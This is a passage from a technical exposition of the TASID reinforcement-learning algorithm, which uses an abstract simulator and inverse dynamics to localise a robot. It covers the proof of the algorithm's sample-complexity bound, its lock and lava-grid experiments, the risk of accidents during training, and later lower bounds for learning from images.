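Robustness in this sense also does not guarantee safety. If the reward is 1 for reaching the room and 0 otherwise, falling down the stairs and running out of time both earn 0. If one route has a worst-case fall risk of 9 per cent, and another has a worst-case risk of 10 per cent of running out of time, the robust policy takes the route past the stairs. An engineer can change this by giving a reward of 0.5 for finishing the episode outside the room but undamaged. In the worst case, the first route is then worth 0.91 and the second 0.95, so the robot takes the second. The planner can protect the robot only from harms that somebody has marked on the plan and included in the reward.

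## 2022: learning to locate itself, and why the number of states drops out

The robot has to know where it is to follow the robust policy. In TASID's second stage, it learns to work this out from its camera by learning to recognise only its own movements, not individual places.

Every episode starts at the lift, and each movement on the floor plan has only one result, so the robot's position can be worked out from the movements that have happened since the start. If the wheels never slipped, the robot could do this from its own choices, without a camera or practice. This nearly works when slips are very rare. With η = 0.0001 and 60 moves, a slip happens in at most 0.6 per cent of episodes, so a robot that ignores slips falls at most 0.006 short of the robust policy. With η = 0.1, the robot may get through 60 moves without a slip only once in about 550 episodes, so it has to detect which movements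 actually happened.

Liu and colleagues use the term *shadow action* for the movement that the environment in effect carried out. On most steps, this is the movement the robot chose. After a slip, it is the movement that would have had the same result on the plan.

### The training loop

TASID builds the robot's policy one step at a time. At step 1 the robot is at the lift, so it takes whatever action the robust policy prescribes there. Then, for each step h from 1 to H − 1:

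1. The robot follows the policy it has learned so far for h − 1 moves and records the image x_h.
2. It takes one action a_h, chosen uniformly at random, and records the next image x_{h+1}. It repeats these two steps in n_D separate episodes.
3. From the n_D records it fits an *inverse dynamics model* f_h, which takes two consecutive images and returns a probability for each action. The algorithm searches a set F of candidate models, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights, for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest total log-probability.
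4. The action with the highest probability under f_h becomes the robot's estimate of the shadow action at step h.
5. To find its position at step h + 1, the robot estimates the shadow action for every pair of consecutive images so far and replays these actions on the floor plan, starting at the lift.
6. The policy for step h + 1 is the robust policy's action at that position.

The models are trained on the robot's choices, because the robot isn't told which movements really took place. Even so, the most likely choice is the shadow action. Suppose the robot stands in a corridor and picks each of its three movements equally often. It ends up turned to the left in 94 per cent of the runs in which it chose "left", 5 per cent of those in which it chose "forward" and 2 per cent of those in which it chose "right". It therefore chose "left" in 94 of every 101 runs that end in a left turn. A well-fitted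 model returns "left" for a pair of images showing that turn, even when the robot had chosen "forward" and slipped.

Slips are detectable because the robot takes one random action per training episode, in step 2. If the robot always chose "forward" in that corridor, every recorded action there would be "forward", and the model would return "forward" even after a slip.

### An episode with a slip

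Suppose the room is two squares north and one square east of the lift, and the robot enters the room from the west. On its second move, the finished robot chooses "forward" but turns left.

| Move | Chosen action | Shadow action, as estimated from the images | Position after replaying the shadow actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | forward | one square north, facing north |
| 2 | forward | turn left | one square north, facing west |
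| 3 | turn right | turn right | one square north, facing north |
| 4 | forward | forward | two squares north, facing north |
| 5 | turn right | turn right | two squares north, facing east |
| 6 | forward | forward | in the room |

A robot that calculated its position by replaying its own choices would put itself two squares north after the second move. After turning right and driving forward, it would calculate that it was in the room. But the right turn would only have undone the slip, leaving the robot in the corridor outside, facing north.

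Navigators call this way of finding a position dead reckoning. If the robot misreads one movement, its later positions in that episode are likely to be wrong too. Seeing the lift doors again doesn't correct the error, because TASID compares only consecutive images and never matches an image to a place on the plan.

The same property may make the method less fragile when places look alike. Two corridors that look identical violate the block MDP condition, but driving forward looks the same in both, and "forward" is the right answer in both. The proof does not cover this case, but the method should fail only where different movements in different places can produce the same two images.

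### The theorem and its proof

In the published version of their theorem, Liu and colleagues put the number of real episodes needed to come within ε of the robust policy at

n = O( H³A³ ln(|F|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²) ),

where O means "at most a constant times" and |F| is the number of candidate models. The theorem assumes that F contains a sufficiently accurate model and that the algorithm can find the best-fitting one. For neural networks the second assumption is optimistic, since the usual training methods come with no such guarantee.

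The proof follows one misread movement from its cause to its cost.

1. **The right action has a clear lead.** Let s and s′ be the latent states behind two consecutive images x and x′. If the robot picks its action at random, the exact probability that it picked a is f*(a | x, x′) = T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b T(s′ | s, b). The numerator for an action that leads from s to s′ on the plan is larger than that for any other action by at least 1 − 2η, the difference that requires η to be below 0.5. The sum below is at most A, so the right action leads every wrong one by at least (1 − 2η)/A. If several actions lead to the same state, any of them will do, because replaying them gives the same position.

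2. **The fitted model is close to the exact one on average.** By a standard result on maximum likelihood, which Liu and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Agarwal and others, the average squared total variation distance between f_h and f* is at most 2 ln(|F|/δ)/n_D, with probability at least 1 − δ.

3. **Misreadings are therefore rare.** The fitted model can rank a wrong action first only if its distance from f* is at least half the lead, (1 − 2η)/(2A). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and has average m reaches t in at most a fraction m/t of cases. Applied to the squared distance, it limits the share of misreadings to 8A² ln(|F|/δ) / (n_D(1 − 2η)²).

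4. **The finished robot does not act at random.** In training, a random action matches the one the finished policy would take only once in A times. In the worst case all the misreadings fall on exactly those occasions, so the limit rises by a factor of A, which makes it A³.

5. **There are up to H movements to read.** The chance of at least one misreading in an episode is at most H times the chance at a single step.

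6. **A misreading costs at most H.** Until the first one, the robot does exactly what the robust policy with a perfect decoder would do. After it, the robot may lose everything, but an episode is never worth more than H.

The total expected loss is then at most 8H²A³ ln(|F|/δ) / (n_D(1 − 2η)²). Setting this equal to ε gives

n_D = 8H²A³ ln(|F|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

which is the number of episodes that the algorithm prescribes for each step. There are H − 1 steps to train, and this produces the third factor of H.

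Steps 4 and 5 rely on the order in which TASID learns. Once TASID fixes the policy for a step, later rounds never change that policy. The images the robot trains on at step h therefore come from the same distribution as those it will see at that step after training.

The number of episodes TASID needs grows with 1/ε, whereas in many results in this field it grows with 1/ε². TASID does better because the robot only has to rank the right action first, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. The right action's lead over the other actions leaves some room for error.

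### H³ or H⁴

In the appendix to the May 2022 preprint, Liu and colleagues prove a bound that grows with H⁴, and they say in a footnote that the H³ in their main text is a mistake. The inconsistency remains in the published paper, which has H³ in its theorem and H⁴ and the same footnote in its supplement.

The two calculations differ in how they count the loss from a misreading. The appendix counts wrong *actions*. One misread movement can spoil every action after it, up to H of them, and the appendix allows a loss of up to H for each. A single misreading can therefore count as a loss of H², although the whole episode is worth at most H. Counting the *episodes* that contain a misreading, as in steps 5 and 6 above, avoids this and gives H³.

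So the theorem seems to be right about the horizon, and the concession in the footnote goes too far. Following the appendix exactly would mean collecting H times as many episodes as necessary. The result in step 2 does need a small correction, because it has to hold at all H − 1 steps at once, which strictly means replacing δ with δ/H. This adds ln H to the logarithm, or 2.3 if H is 10, which makes no practical difference.

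### Where the states went

The number of states, S, does not appear in these six steps. The robot has to identify which of A possible movements it has just made, and the example robot has three. HOMER, by Misra and colleagues, and the earlier algorithm by Du and colleagues have no map, so they have to sort images by place, and there may be thousands of places. TASID gets the states from the floor plan and has to learn only the link between images and movements.

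The number of possible images drops out at step 1. The probability that the camera takes a particular picture of a doorway depends on where the robot is, not on the movement that brought it there. That probability appears in both the numerator and the sum in the denominator, so it cancels.

The robot also learns only about places it passes through. Its training episodes follow the policy learned so far, up to the last random action, so they include almost no data from a wing of the building far from the route, and the robot doesn't need that data.

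Inverse dynamics models could not achieve this without the map. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that using such a model to decide which images belong to the same state can fail, even if every action has a fixed result. The model does not have to distinguish two places if no single state leads directly to both. For example, a robot may enter one office by driving forward from the north corridor and another by driving forward from the south corridor. The model can correctly predict "forward" in both cases without distinguishing the offices, so the agent may treat them as one place, learn a route to one and never visit the other. TASID distinguishes them because the robot's earlier movements lead to different squares on the plan.

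TASID still requires knowledge of the states. When no plan of the environment exists, Liu and colleagues suggest learning the structure of one environment with an algorithm such as HOMER and using the result as the abstract simulator for another. In a hotel with twenty floors that are identical except for their carpets, a robot would have to explore one floor strategically and could learn the other nineteen with TASID.

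TASID depends on the starting point as well as the map, because the replay begins there. If a fraction ε₀ of episodes starts somewhere else, the guaranteed value drops by up to Hε₀. Liu and colleagues also extend TASID to a robot that may start at any of N known points, such as charging stations. The robot first learns to group its opening images by station, using a variant of HOMER's training method, but it doesn't know which group belongs to which station. So for each group, it runs TASID once for every station, as if it had started there, and keeps the policy with the highest measured average reward.

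With ten stations this takes a hundred runs of TASID, and in ninety of them the robot navigates based on a wrong position. The bound contains terms that grow with N² and N⁴. The plan lists the stations but doesn't show which one is in front of the camera, so the robot needs real episodes to find out.

### What ln|F| can hide

Liu and colleagues claim only that there is no *explicit* dependence on the number of states. The number of states could still matter implicitly through ln|F|, the logarithm of the number of candidate models the algorithm chooses from. Whether it does depends on what the building looks like.

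In an ordinary building, a few general rules may be enough. When the robot drives forward, the view spreads outwards from the centre of the image, and when it turns left, everything shifts right. These rules work in any corridor, so a network that has learned them doesn't need to grow when somebody adds a wing to the building.

The opposite extreme is a building where the camera sees only a code number in each state, and the numbers follow no pattern. No general rule connects two code numbers to a movement, so the model has to store which code belongs to which state, and F has to allow for every possible assignment. With 4,800 states there are 4,800! assignments, and the logarithm of this number is about 36,000. Doubling the number of states raises the logarithm to about 78,000. The bound then grows slightly faster than in proportion to S, so the formula no longer gives a saving.

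Some of it remains in practice, because F has to be accurate only for images that the robot encounters in training. If 200 states make up nearly all of these, the robot needs to learn only which codes belong to those 200. There are at most 4,800²⁰⁰ ways to assign them, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,700. The sample complexity then depends mainly on the length and surroundings of the route, and only weakly on the size of the building.

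The accuracy that the theorem demands of F creates a similar difficulty. In the published version, the exact probabilities may exceed those of the best model in F by a factor of at most 1 + ε_F, where

ε_F ≤ (1 − 2η)² / (8H⁴A³).

With ten steps, five actions and η = 0.1, this limit is about 6 in 100 million. It should be smaller by another factor of ε for the errors in the proof to add up to no more than ε. Liu and colleagues do not consider the condition restrictive, because an engineer can always choose a more expressive set of models, such as a larger network. That is true, but a larger network has a larger ln|F|. The theorem does not give the size of ln|F| needed for a camera in a big and varied building, so the bound could still depend on the number of states through ln|F|.

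### Seventy billion episodes

Liu and colleagues illustrate the size of ln|F| with a neural network that has 1,000 weights of 64 bits each, which is tiny by current standards. The network has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln|F| is 64,000 × ln 2, or about 44,400.

Take H = 10, A = 5, η = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The right action then leads by at least 0.8/5 = 0.16, and a misreading requires a distance of at least 0.08, or 0.0064 when squared. Since an episode can be worth up to 10, an expected loss of 0.1 permits a misreading in one episode in a hundred. That is one in a thousand at each step, and one in five thousand when the robot acts at random. The average squared distance must therefore be no more than 0.0064/5,000, or about 1.3 in a million. To get there, the robot needs

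n_D ≈ 2 × 44,400 / (1.28 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰

episodes for each step. At one move a second, collecting the data for all nine steps would take about 100,000 years. The published theorem even doubles the number, because it runs the algorithm with ε/2 and reserves the other half of the permitted loss for the inaccuracy of F.

This figure is too large to be useful for planning an experiment. In their tests on a simulated lock, Liu and colleagues did not use the formula and tried between 1,000 and 10,000 episodes per step. Much of the excess comes from the proof. Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of errors, and step 4 assumes that all the errors fall on the actions the robot will later take. The term ln|F| also counts every bit of every weight, whether or not it affects the output. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 64 would therefore cut the bound to an eighth, although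 the robot is unlikely to learn eight times faster as a result.

The bound is more useful for predicting how the sample complexity changes. Doubling either the horizon or the number of actions multiplies the bound by eight. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies it by 16, and it grows without limit as η approaches 0.5, because the right action's lead shrinks to zero. Doubling the size of the building doesn't change the bound if the set of models stays the same.

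It also allows a rough comparison with the bound for HOMER, which learns without a map. For the floor with 4,800 states and three actions, and a probability of 0.01 for the hardest state to reach, the bound that Misra and colleagues proved is about 10³⁷ episodes per step, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The example robot makes 60 moves and can receive a reward of at most 1 per episode, so a misreading reduces its reward by at most 1 instead of H. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and the same small network, TASID needs at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes. Both figures are loose upper limits, and HOMER achieves more with its episodes, since it prepares the robot for any task in the building and needs no plan. Even so, loose proofs alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 27 orders of magnitude, most of which comes from the eighth power of the number of states in HOMER's bound.

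## 2022: what the experiments showed, and what risk remains during training

TASID's theorem allows for billions of episodes even on a small problem, so it is little help in predicting how many the algorithm needs in practice. Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, a combination lock that random exploration fails to solve and a grid world with lava.

### A lock with three lanes

At every step of the lock, the agent is in one of three lanes and chooses among ten actions. In the first lane, one action keeps it there and the other nine move it to the second lane. In the second lane, one action keeps it there, another takes it back to the first, and the remaining eight move it to the third, which it can never leave. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing in the second lane, 9.5 for the first, and 0 for the third. The right actions differ from state to state.

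The smaller rewards are misleading. Dropping from the second lane into the third gives an immediate reward of 1, while each step along the first lane gives a reward of −1/H. An agent that acts at random usually collects the reward of 1 within a few moves. Its chance of getting through 40 steps without dropping into the third lane is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵.

The target environment has a perturbation level of η = 0.1, so with probability 0.1 it replaces the chosen action with a draw from a random distribution over the ten actions. The policy that looks best in the simulator moves to the second lane and stays there, but these slips make it perform poorly. If the draws fell evenly on all ten actions, this policy would drop into the third lane with probability 0.08 per step and reach the end of a 40-step lock in only about 4 per cent of episodes. A policy that keeps to the first lane, and returns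 to it after a slip, would reach the end in about 77 per cent. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why the robust policy aims for the first lane.

The agent cannot see its lane directly. It receives a list of numbers (64 when H = 40) that encodes the step and lane with some noise added, and a fixed shuffling and mixing of the numbers obscures this encoding. TASID has the combination from the start, because the abstract simulator contains it, so it only has to learn to detect from the numbers which action the environment carried out.

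### The four baselines

Liu and colleagues compared TASID with four versions of PPO, a common learning algorithm that explores at random. The first was PPO alone, and the second added an exploration bonus called random network distillation. Misra and colleagues had used the same bonus in their tests of HOMER. In their description, one neural network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to predict the first network's output from the observations the agent has collected. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives the prediction error as extra reward.

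The other two baselines were the same pair with *domain randomization*, which means training in many randomly altered simulators so that the policy learns to handle their differences. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that a model trained with enough variety in the simulator may treat the real world as one more variation. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

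Domain randomization, which trains on varied simulator parameters, is a serious competitor. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists it among the most common ways to deal with the mismatch between simulation and reality. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe a real quadrotor that flew on a policy trained in randomized simulations, and a robot hand that learned to handle a Rubik's Cube. They also describe a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics was not enough until engineers improved their model of its motors. Engineers still choose how widely to vary the simulator largely by trial and error.

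Liu and colleagues gave this method a lot of help on the lock. It first trained for 500,000 simulated episodes, with a new shuffling of the numbers and new slip probabilities every 100 episodes. The simulators used the correct η and generated observations correctly except for the particular shuffling, which TASID did not know either. The researchers also tried EPOpt, a cautious variant that learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. He and Xu judge that such caution helps when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, and otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

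### Results on the lock

Each algorithm had five runs with different random seeds and at most 500,000 episodes in the target environment. A run solved the lock when its moving average of rewards reached 95 per cent of the robust policy's value. The table gives the median number of episodes, with a dash where fewer than three of the five runs succeeded.

| Horizon | TASID | PPO | PPO with bonus | PPO with domain randomization | PPO with both |
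|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17,000 | 69,000 | 18,000 | 77,000 | 53,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 | – | 141,000 | – | 214,000 |
| 15 | 42,000 | – | 147,000 | – | – |
| 20 | 54,000 | – | 459,000 | – | – |
| 25 | 142,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 40 | 156,000 | – | – | – | – |

PPO alone solved only the shortest lock, and adding domain randomization did not enable it to solve longer ones. With the exploration bonus, PPO solved locks of up to 20 steps. At 25 steps its median run failed, although two of the five runs succeeded. TASID solved every length. At 40 steps, it trained on the first 100,000 episodes and did not change its policy afterwards. The table shows a higher episode count because the moving average still included the poor rewards from training.

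Adding domain randomization to the bonus made the results worse. Liu and colleagues think this happened because each new randomization changes the numbers that familiar states produce, so the agent earns a bonus without finding anything new.

The 100,000 episodes are 2,500 for each of the 40 steps. The results for 10, 15 and 20 steps are a little above 2,500 episodes per step, which suggests that the same number per step was enough for all four horizons. The total would then grow in proportion to the horizon, whereas the theorem's bound grows with the cube of the horizon.

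TASID learned faster than PPO with the bonus in both versions of the paper, but how much faster is less certain. In the May 2022 preprint, where Liu and colleagues used a somewhat different set-up, TASID needed a median of 48,000 episodes at 20 steps and PPO with the bonus needed 90,000. That made TASID about twice as fast, compared with more than eight times as fast in the published version. At 40 steps, TASID needed about 393,000 episodes in the preprint, while PPO with the bonus failed in both versions.

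### What the baselines lacked

TASID starts out knowing the lock's combination, while PPO, with or without the bonus, starts with no prior knowledge. PPO's failure on long locks in both cases confirms that knowing the combination is valuable, but any method that could use it would have had a large advantage over PPO.

The two baselines with domain randomization did train on the correct lanes and actions. But they had to discover the combination by running PPO in the simulators, where PPO is as bad at finding it as in the target environment. Liu and colleagues did not test a stronger baseline that would have computed the robust policy by planning, as TASID does, and then trained a network to imitate it across the randomized simulators.

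The baselines also had no memory. A small two-layer network chose each action from the current observation alone. One observation is not enough to work out an unknown shuffling, so such a policy can hardly succeed before it has trained in the target environment. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) mentions several projects that used recurrent networks, which remember earlier observations. Such a network might detect a change in the number that encodes the lane and infer a slip from it.

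Theory gives little reason to expect plain domain randomization to work well on this lock. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a 2022 result that bounds the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality, but the bound grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. With 40 steps, the shuffling rearranges 44 numbers, so N is about 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ and the bound is too large to be useful.

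The most informative comparison that Liu and colleagues left out is with HOMER, which explores strategically without a map. Without it, their experiment does not show how many fewer episodes are needed with the simulator than with the best available search. On the similar lock used by Misra and colleagues, HOMER reached half of the best possible value at every length up to 100 steps, in runs of at most 10 million episodes, while PPO with the exploration bonus reached it only at lengths of 25 steps or fewer.

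The lock also doesn't test whether sample complexity is independent of the number of states. Even with 40 steps, it has only 123 states, far fewer than the 4,800 on the example robot's floor.

### A grid world with lava

The second task uses MiniGrid, a simple simulated world of square tiles. The agent has to reach a goal tile while avoiding lava. It can move forward, turn left, turn right, or turn either way and move forward in a single action. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching lava, and −0.01 for every other step. The agent sees a 56 by 56 pixel image of the 7 by 7 tiles in front of it, with random noise on the background.

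Two routes lead to the goal. The top route is shorter, but a wrong movement there is more likely to put the agent in the lava. With η = 0.1, the robust policy takes the longer bottom route, and TASID has to learn to follow it from the images.

Liu and colleagues then raised η from 0.1 to 0.5. For a fixed number of episodes, the theorem implies that the shortfall from the robust policy grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². They plotted the results against the curve 0.025/(1 − 2η)², which gives a shortfall of 0.04 at η = 0.1, 0.16 at 0.3 and 0.63 at 0.4. TASID's results followed this curve up to 0.3 and were better than the curve above 0.3. At 0.5 the theorem gives no guarantee, but the learned policy did better than acting at random.

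This is only a loose check of the theory. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues compared their results with a different formula, 1/(1 − 2η), and reported a match up to η = 0.4. If both formulas fit over most of the range, the experiment does little to distinguish between them. It does show that performance declines gradually as slips become more common.

### Taller maps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the number of states matters by increasing the height of the map from 10 tiles to 100, which increased the number of states tenfold. They kept the number of training episodes the same (200,000 according to the plots, but 500,000 according to the appendix) and saw no significant drop in performance.

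The result agrees with the theory, but the test was easy. The width, general layout and horizon stayed the same, so the agent still had to reach the goal in the same number of steps. TASID trains only along its route, and it probably had no reason to visit most of the added tiles. In real buildings, larger floors often have longer routes, which take more episodes to learn.

The taller maps also used the same kinds of tile, so one small network could learn to recognise movements in all of them. The experiment did not test maps whose new parts look different and need a larger set of candidate models. Liu and colleagues report no baselines for the grid world, so their results do not show how quickly an exploring agent would have fallen behind as the map grew.

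The grid world may violate the theory's block MDP condition, because many places on a tall map probably look alike through a window of 7 by 7 tiles. TASID may have worked anyway because it compares only consecutive images.

Both tasks ran entirely in software, without photographs or a physical robot. The researchers also generated the slips according to their own definition of an η-perturbation, so the experiments do not show how TASID performs under other kinds of error.

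### Accidents during training

Liu and colleagues argue for TASID on grounds of cost, and their theorem is about the number of episodes, not the number of accidents. The estimates of harm below are therefore inferences from the training loop, not results from their paper.

Suppose the robot is next to lava when it takes the one random action of a training episode, and one of its five actions leads into the lava. It then chooses that action in about a fifth of these episodes. Slips can cause or prevent an accident, so with η = 0.1 the robot enters the lava in between 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9) and 28 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) of these episodes. After training, the robot would choose a safe action at the same place and enter the lava at most 10 per cent of the time.

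Over the whole of training, the expected number of times the robot chooses a harmful action at random is

n_D · Σ_h E[k(s_h)] / A,

where n_D is the number of episodes per step, s_h is the robot's state at step h, and k(s_h) is the number of harmful actions there. The sum covers the H − 1 steps that TASID trains. For example, take a route with 20 such steps, two of them next to lava with one harmful action each. With 2,500 episodes per step, the robot chooses to enter the lava about 2,500 × 2/5 = 1,000 times in 50,000 episodes. In a simulation these accidents cost nothing. A real robot could not survive them, although they make up only 2 per cent of the episodes.

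The order of training somewhat limits the harm. TASID extends the policy one step at a time, so the robot only has to follow the part of the route it has already learned and then take one random action. An operator can stop it as soon as it has recorded the next image, because TASID uses nothing that happens later. By contrast, PPO runs an unfinished policy through whole episodes and may try a random action at any step.

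### Fewer dangerous places, more visits to each

An agent that seeks out every state visits every place beside the lava, including those on routes it will never use, and tries every action there. HOMER even trains policies to reach the lava. Misra and colleagues plotted how often HOMER visited each state of their lock, and the visits hardly declined between the first step and the hundredth, whereas the baselines rarely got far into it.

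TASID avoids most of these places, but it isn't necessarily safer than an agent that explores the whole floor, because it repeatedly returns to the dangerous places on its route. Suppose a floor has 50 combinations of square and heading from which one movement leads over an edge. An agent that tries each of these movements 100 times falls 5,000 times. With five actions and 2,500 episodes per step, TASID chooses such a movement about 500 times for each step of its route that has one. It therefore falls about 1,000 times if its route has two such steps, and about 5,000 times if it has ten. The exploring agent does have the easier task in this example, since it can observe its state.

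The robust policy helps during training when it chooses a route with fewer dangerous steps, as in the grid world, but it doesn't affect the random action. An engineer could use the map to exclude known dangers from the random choice, but this works only if the robot is right about where it is. The theorem also assumes that the robot chooses uniformly among all its actions.

### Dangers missing from the reward

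The agent in the grid world takes the long way round because the designer set the reward for lava at −1. Ending in lava instead of at the goal lowers the return by 2 points, as much as 200 extra steps would. A ten-step detour lowers it by 0.1, so the detour is worth taking only if it reduces the chance of ending in lava by more than five percentage points. Few engineers would accept that trade-off if the lava represented a person on the floor.

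They could change the penalty to −100. A ten-step detour would then be worth taking even if it reduced the chance of an accident by only about 0.1 percentage points. But a misread movement could now lose the robot about 101 points instead of 2, so the theorem would require about 50 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Each of those episodes includes a random action, so although a larger penalty makes the finished robot more careful, it may also lead to many more accidents during learning.

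TASID does not learn about danger from these accidents either. Its training loop records two images and the action between them, and discards the reward. The robust policy comes entirely from the simulator and is final before the robot first moves. If the map shows floor where there is lava, the finished policy will treat the lava as floor, however often the robot falls in during training.

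## 2022 to 2026: relaxing the assumptions about the simulator and the hidden state

Besides a correct map, TASID needs an engineer to supply the perturbation level η, every episode to start at the same known point, and most movements to go as planned. Each image must also come from only one latent state, and that state must include everything that affects the next movement. Liu and colleagues relaxed the conditions on η and the starting point themselves. They ended their paper by asking whether an algorithm could drop the requirement of nearly deterministic movements without needing more real trials in a larger building. Later work suggests that in general it cannot, though there are useful exceptions.

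### An unknown perturbation level

The binary search for η runs TASID with a trial value and checks whether the resulting policy achieves the guaranteed performance. Liu and colleagues do not describe the check in detail. Their theorem compares the learned policy with the robust policy run with a perfect decoder, which nobody has. A workable check is to calculate the robust policy's guaranteed value from the plan for the trial η, then accept the learned policy if its average reward in the building is no more than ε below that value.

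When a policy clearly fails, some assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one. The trial η may be too low, but a missing wall or a network too small to recognise the movements could also be the cause. The search would raise η in every case, from 1/4 to 3/8 and then to 7/16. TASID's bound grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so each increase quadruples the number of episodes, and neither increase would correct a missing wall.

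Passing also doesn't prove that the trial η is correct. On the floor with the slippery patch of polished stone, where the true level is 0.3, a robot whose route never crosses the stone can pass with η = 1/16. The policy is good enough for this task, because the robot achieved the reward in the real building. But the engineer can't safely reuse this η for a task whose route crosses the stone.

A policy with a good average can also cause rare accidents. If an episode is worth at most 1, about 920 test episodes are enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the true value is no more than 0.05 below the measured average. If the robot never falls down the stairs in those episodes, they rule out only a fall rate above about 1 in 200 at the same confidence. The search also tries a lower η after every success, so it tests less and less cautious policies on the real robot.

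Neither the number of runs nor the number of test episodes depends on the number of states, so the search keeps TASID's main advantage.

### Several starting points

Liu and colleagues consider a robot that may start at any of N charging stations. They sort its opening images into bins with a variant of HOMER's training method that assigns the earlier image of each pair to a bin, instead of the later one. Two places could sometimes share a bin without harm in HOMER, but if two stations shared one here, the robot would replay its movements from the wrong station.

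Training teaches the model to separate two stations only if they lead to different results. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that, for any two stations, the same action leads to distributions over next states that are at least a total variation distance Γ apart. They also assume that at least a fraction μ_min of episodes start at each station. Most floor plans easily meet the first condition, but a plan fails it if two stations stand one behind the other, both facing a wall. Driving forward from the rear station takes the robot to the front one, and driving forward from the front station leaves it where it is. Both moves end in the same state, so Γ is zero.

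The number of episodes needed for the sorting grows with

H²N⁴A⁴ / (ε²Γ²μ_min⁴),

multiplied by a measure of how many models the algorithm can choose from. (The theorem has η in place of μ_min, but the step of the proof that it relies on has μ_min.) The least-used station accounts for at most 1/N of episodes, so 1/μ_min⁴ is at least N⁴ and the whole expression grows at least with N⁸. Doubling the number of stations therefore multiplies it by 256 or more.

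The number of states still does not appear. For a robot that starts at one of a few charging stations in a large building, this is a real saving, at least in theory. But if people can switch the robot on anywhere, every state is a possible starting point, so N equals S and the advantage disappears.

### When a complete map is not enough

In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied agents that could learn quickly from visible states but receive images instead. They kept the block MDP condition and assumed that the right decoder belongs to a known set Φ. Ideally, the number of episodes needed would be polynomial in log|Φ| and in the number needed with visible states.

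They proved that this can fail even if the agent knows every transition probability and reward in advance. With visible states, such an agent would need no trials at all. With images, it needs at least on the order of

min{ √S, 2^Ω(H)/H, |Φ|/log|Φ| }

episodes in the worst case.

The proof uses a set of binary trees, which we can picture as 1,024 office blocks. In each block, ten successive forks in the corridor lead to 1,024 numbered rooms. Every episode starts in the lobby of a randomly chosen block, and the reward is in the room with the same number as the block. A sign in the lobby shows the block's number, but all the signs are shifted by the same unknown amount, so block 17 might be labelled 20. The robot has a perfect map and only needs to find the shift. Each possible shift corresponds to one decoder, and a failed attempt rules out only one of the 1,024. The robot therefore needs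 about 512 attempts on average, as in the corridor of closed doors, although the natural logarithm of the number of decoders is only about 7.

Every movement in this example has a fixed result, and only the starting point is random. If the robot always started in the same known block, it could ignore the sign. TASID can handle random slips because the images show each slip as one of a few possible movements, but no movement reveals which block the robot is in.

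The result also limits how far TASID's extension to several starting points can be improved. The lobbies satisfy the separation condition, since the same move never leads from two different blocks to the same place. Any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of N/log N episodes in this case. A better proof may well reduce N⁸, but the number of episodes must still grow with N.

Amortila and colleagues then examined the conditions that theorists use to guarantee efficient learning in large state spaces, and found that most no longer guarantee it when the agent receives images. Many of these conditions require the values of states to follow a simple formula. An agent can't use the formula until it has a good decoder, and the formula alone doesn't provide enough information to learn one. Conditions on the transitions are sufficient in some cases. Environments with few states also remain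 learnable, but the number of trials needed grows with the number of states.

### A condition that restores learning

The main exception that Amortila and colleagues found is a condition called *pushforward coverability*. It requires a fixed probability distribution μ over the states such that no action, taken in any state, makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is under μ. At each step, the smallest possible C is

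C = min_μ max_{s, a, s′} T(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′).

If C is small, one set of states drawn from μ includes enough examples of everything the agent could encounter after any action. Suppose a system assigns patients to treatment rooms, and each decision affects only which of five waiting lists the next patient comes from. There may be thousands of kinds of patient, but μ can be an even mixture of the five lists, so C is at most 5.

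Under this condition, the number of episodes is polynomial in C, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate models and decoders. The number of states, S, appears only as log log S. Squaring S adds only about 0.7 to that term, so the dependence is negligible in practice.

C is large on an ordinary floor. If movements never go wrong, some action leads to each of the robot's 4,800 states with certainty, so μ must give every state a probability of at least 1/C. This is possible only if C is at least 4,800. If every movement fails one time in ten, C is still about 4,320, and it doubles when the floor doubles in size. So the condition helps most in environments where the results of actions are widely scattered, whereas TASID requires them to be nearly certain. Neither gives a useful guarantee for a robot in a large building where crowds often push it in ways its own movements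 could not reproduce.

The proof also relies on GOLF, an existing algorithm that explores optimistically, much as R-max does. Even when C is small, the agent needs fewer trials but still explores strategically.

### Revealing the position after each episode

Amortila and colleagues avoid their lower bound in another way by letting the agent see the true latent states at the end of each training episode. An engineer could arrange this with temporary tracking cameras on the ceiling, which the finished robot doesn't need.

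Their method alternates between improving the decoder with the revealed states and running an ordinary learning algorithm on the decoded states. If the agent already has an exact model of the movements, including the probabilities of slips, it can plan the best policy without any trials. In that case, if the total reward is at most 1, their bound on the expected loss after T episodes is about H ln|Φ| / T. With H = 60 and the tiny neural network, for which ln|Φ| ≈ 44,400, about 53 million episodes are enough to reduce this bound to ε = 0.05. With the same limit on the reward, three actions and η = 0.1, TASID's bound is about 20 billion episodes for each of the 59 steps it trains, or roughly a trillion in total.

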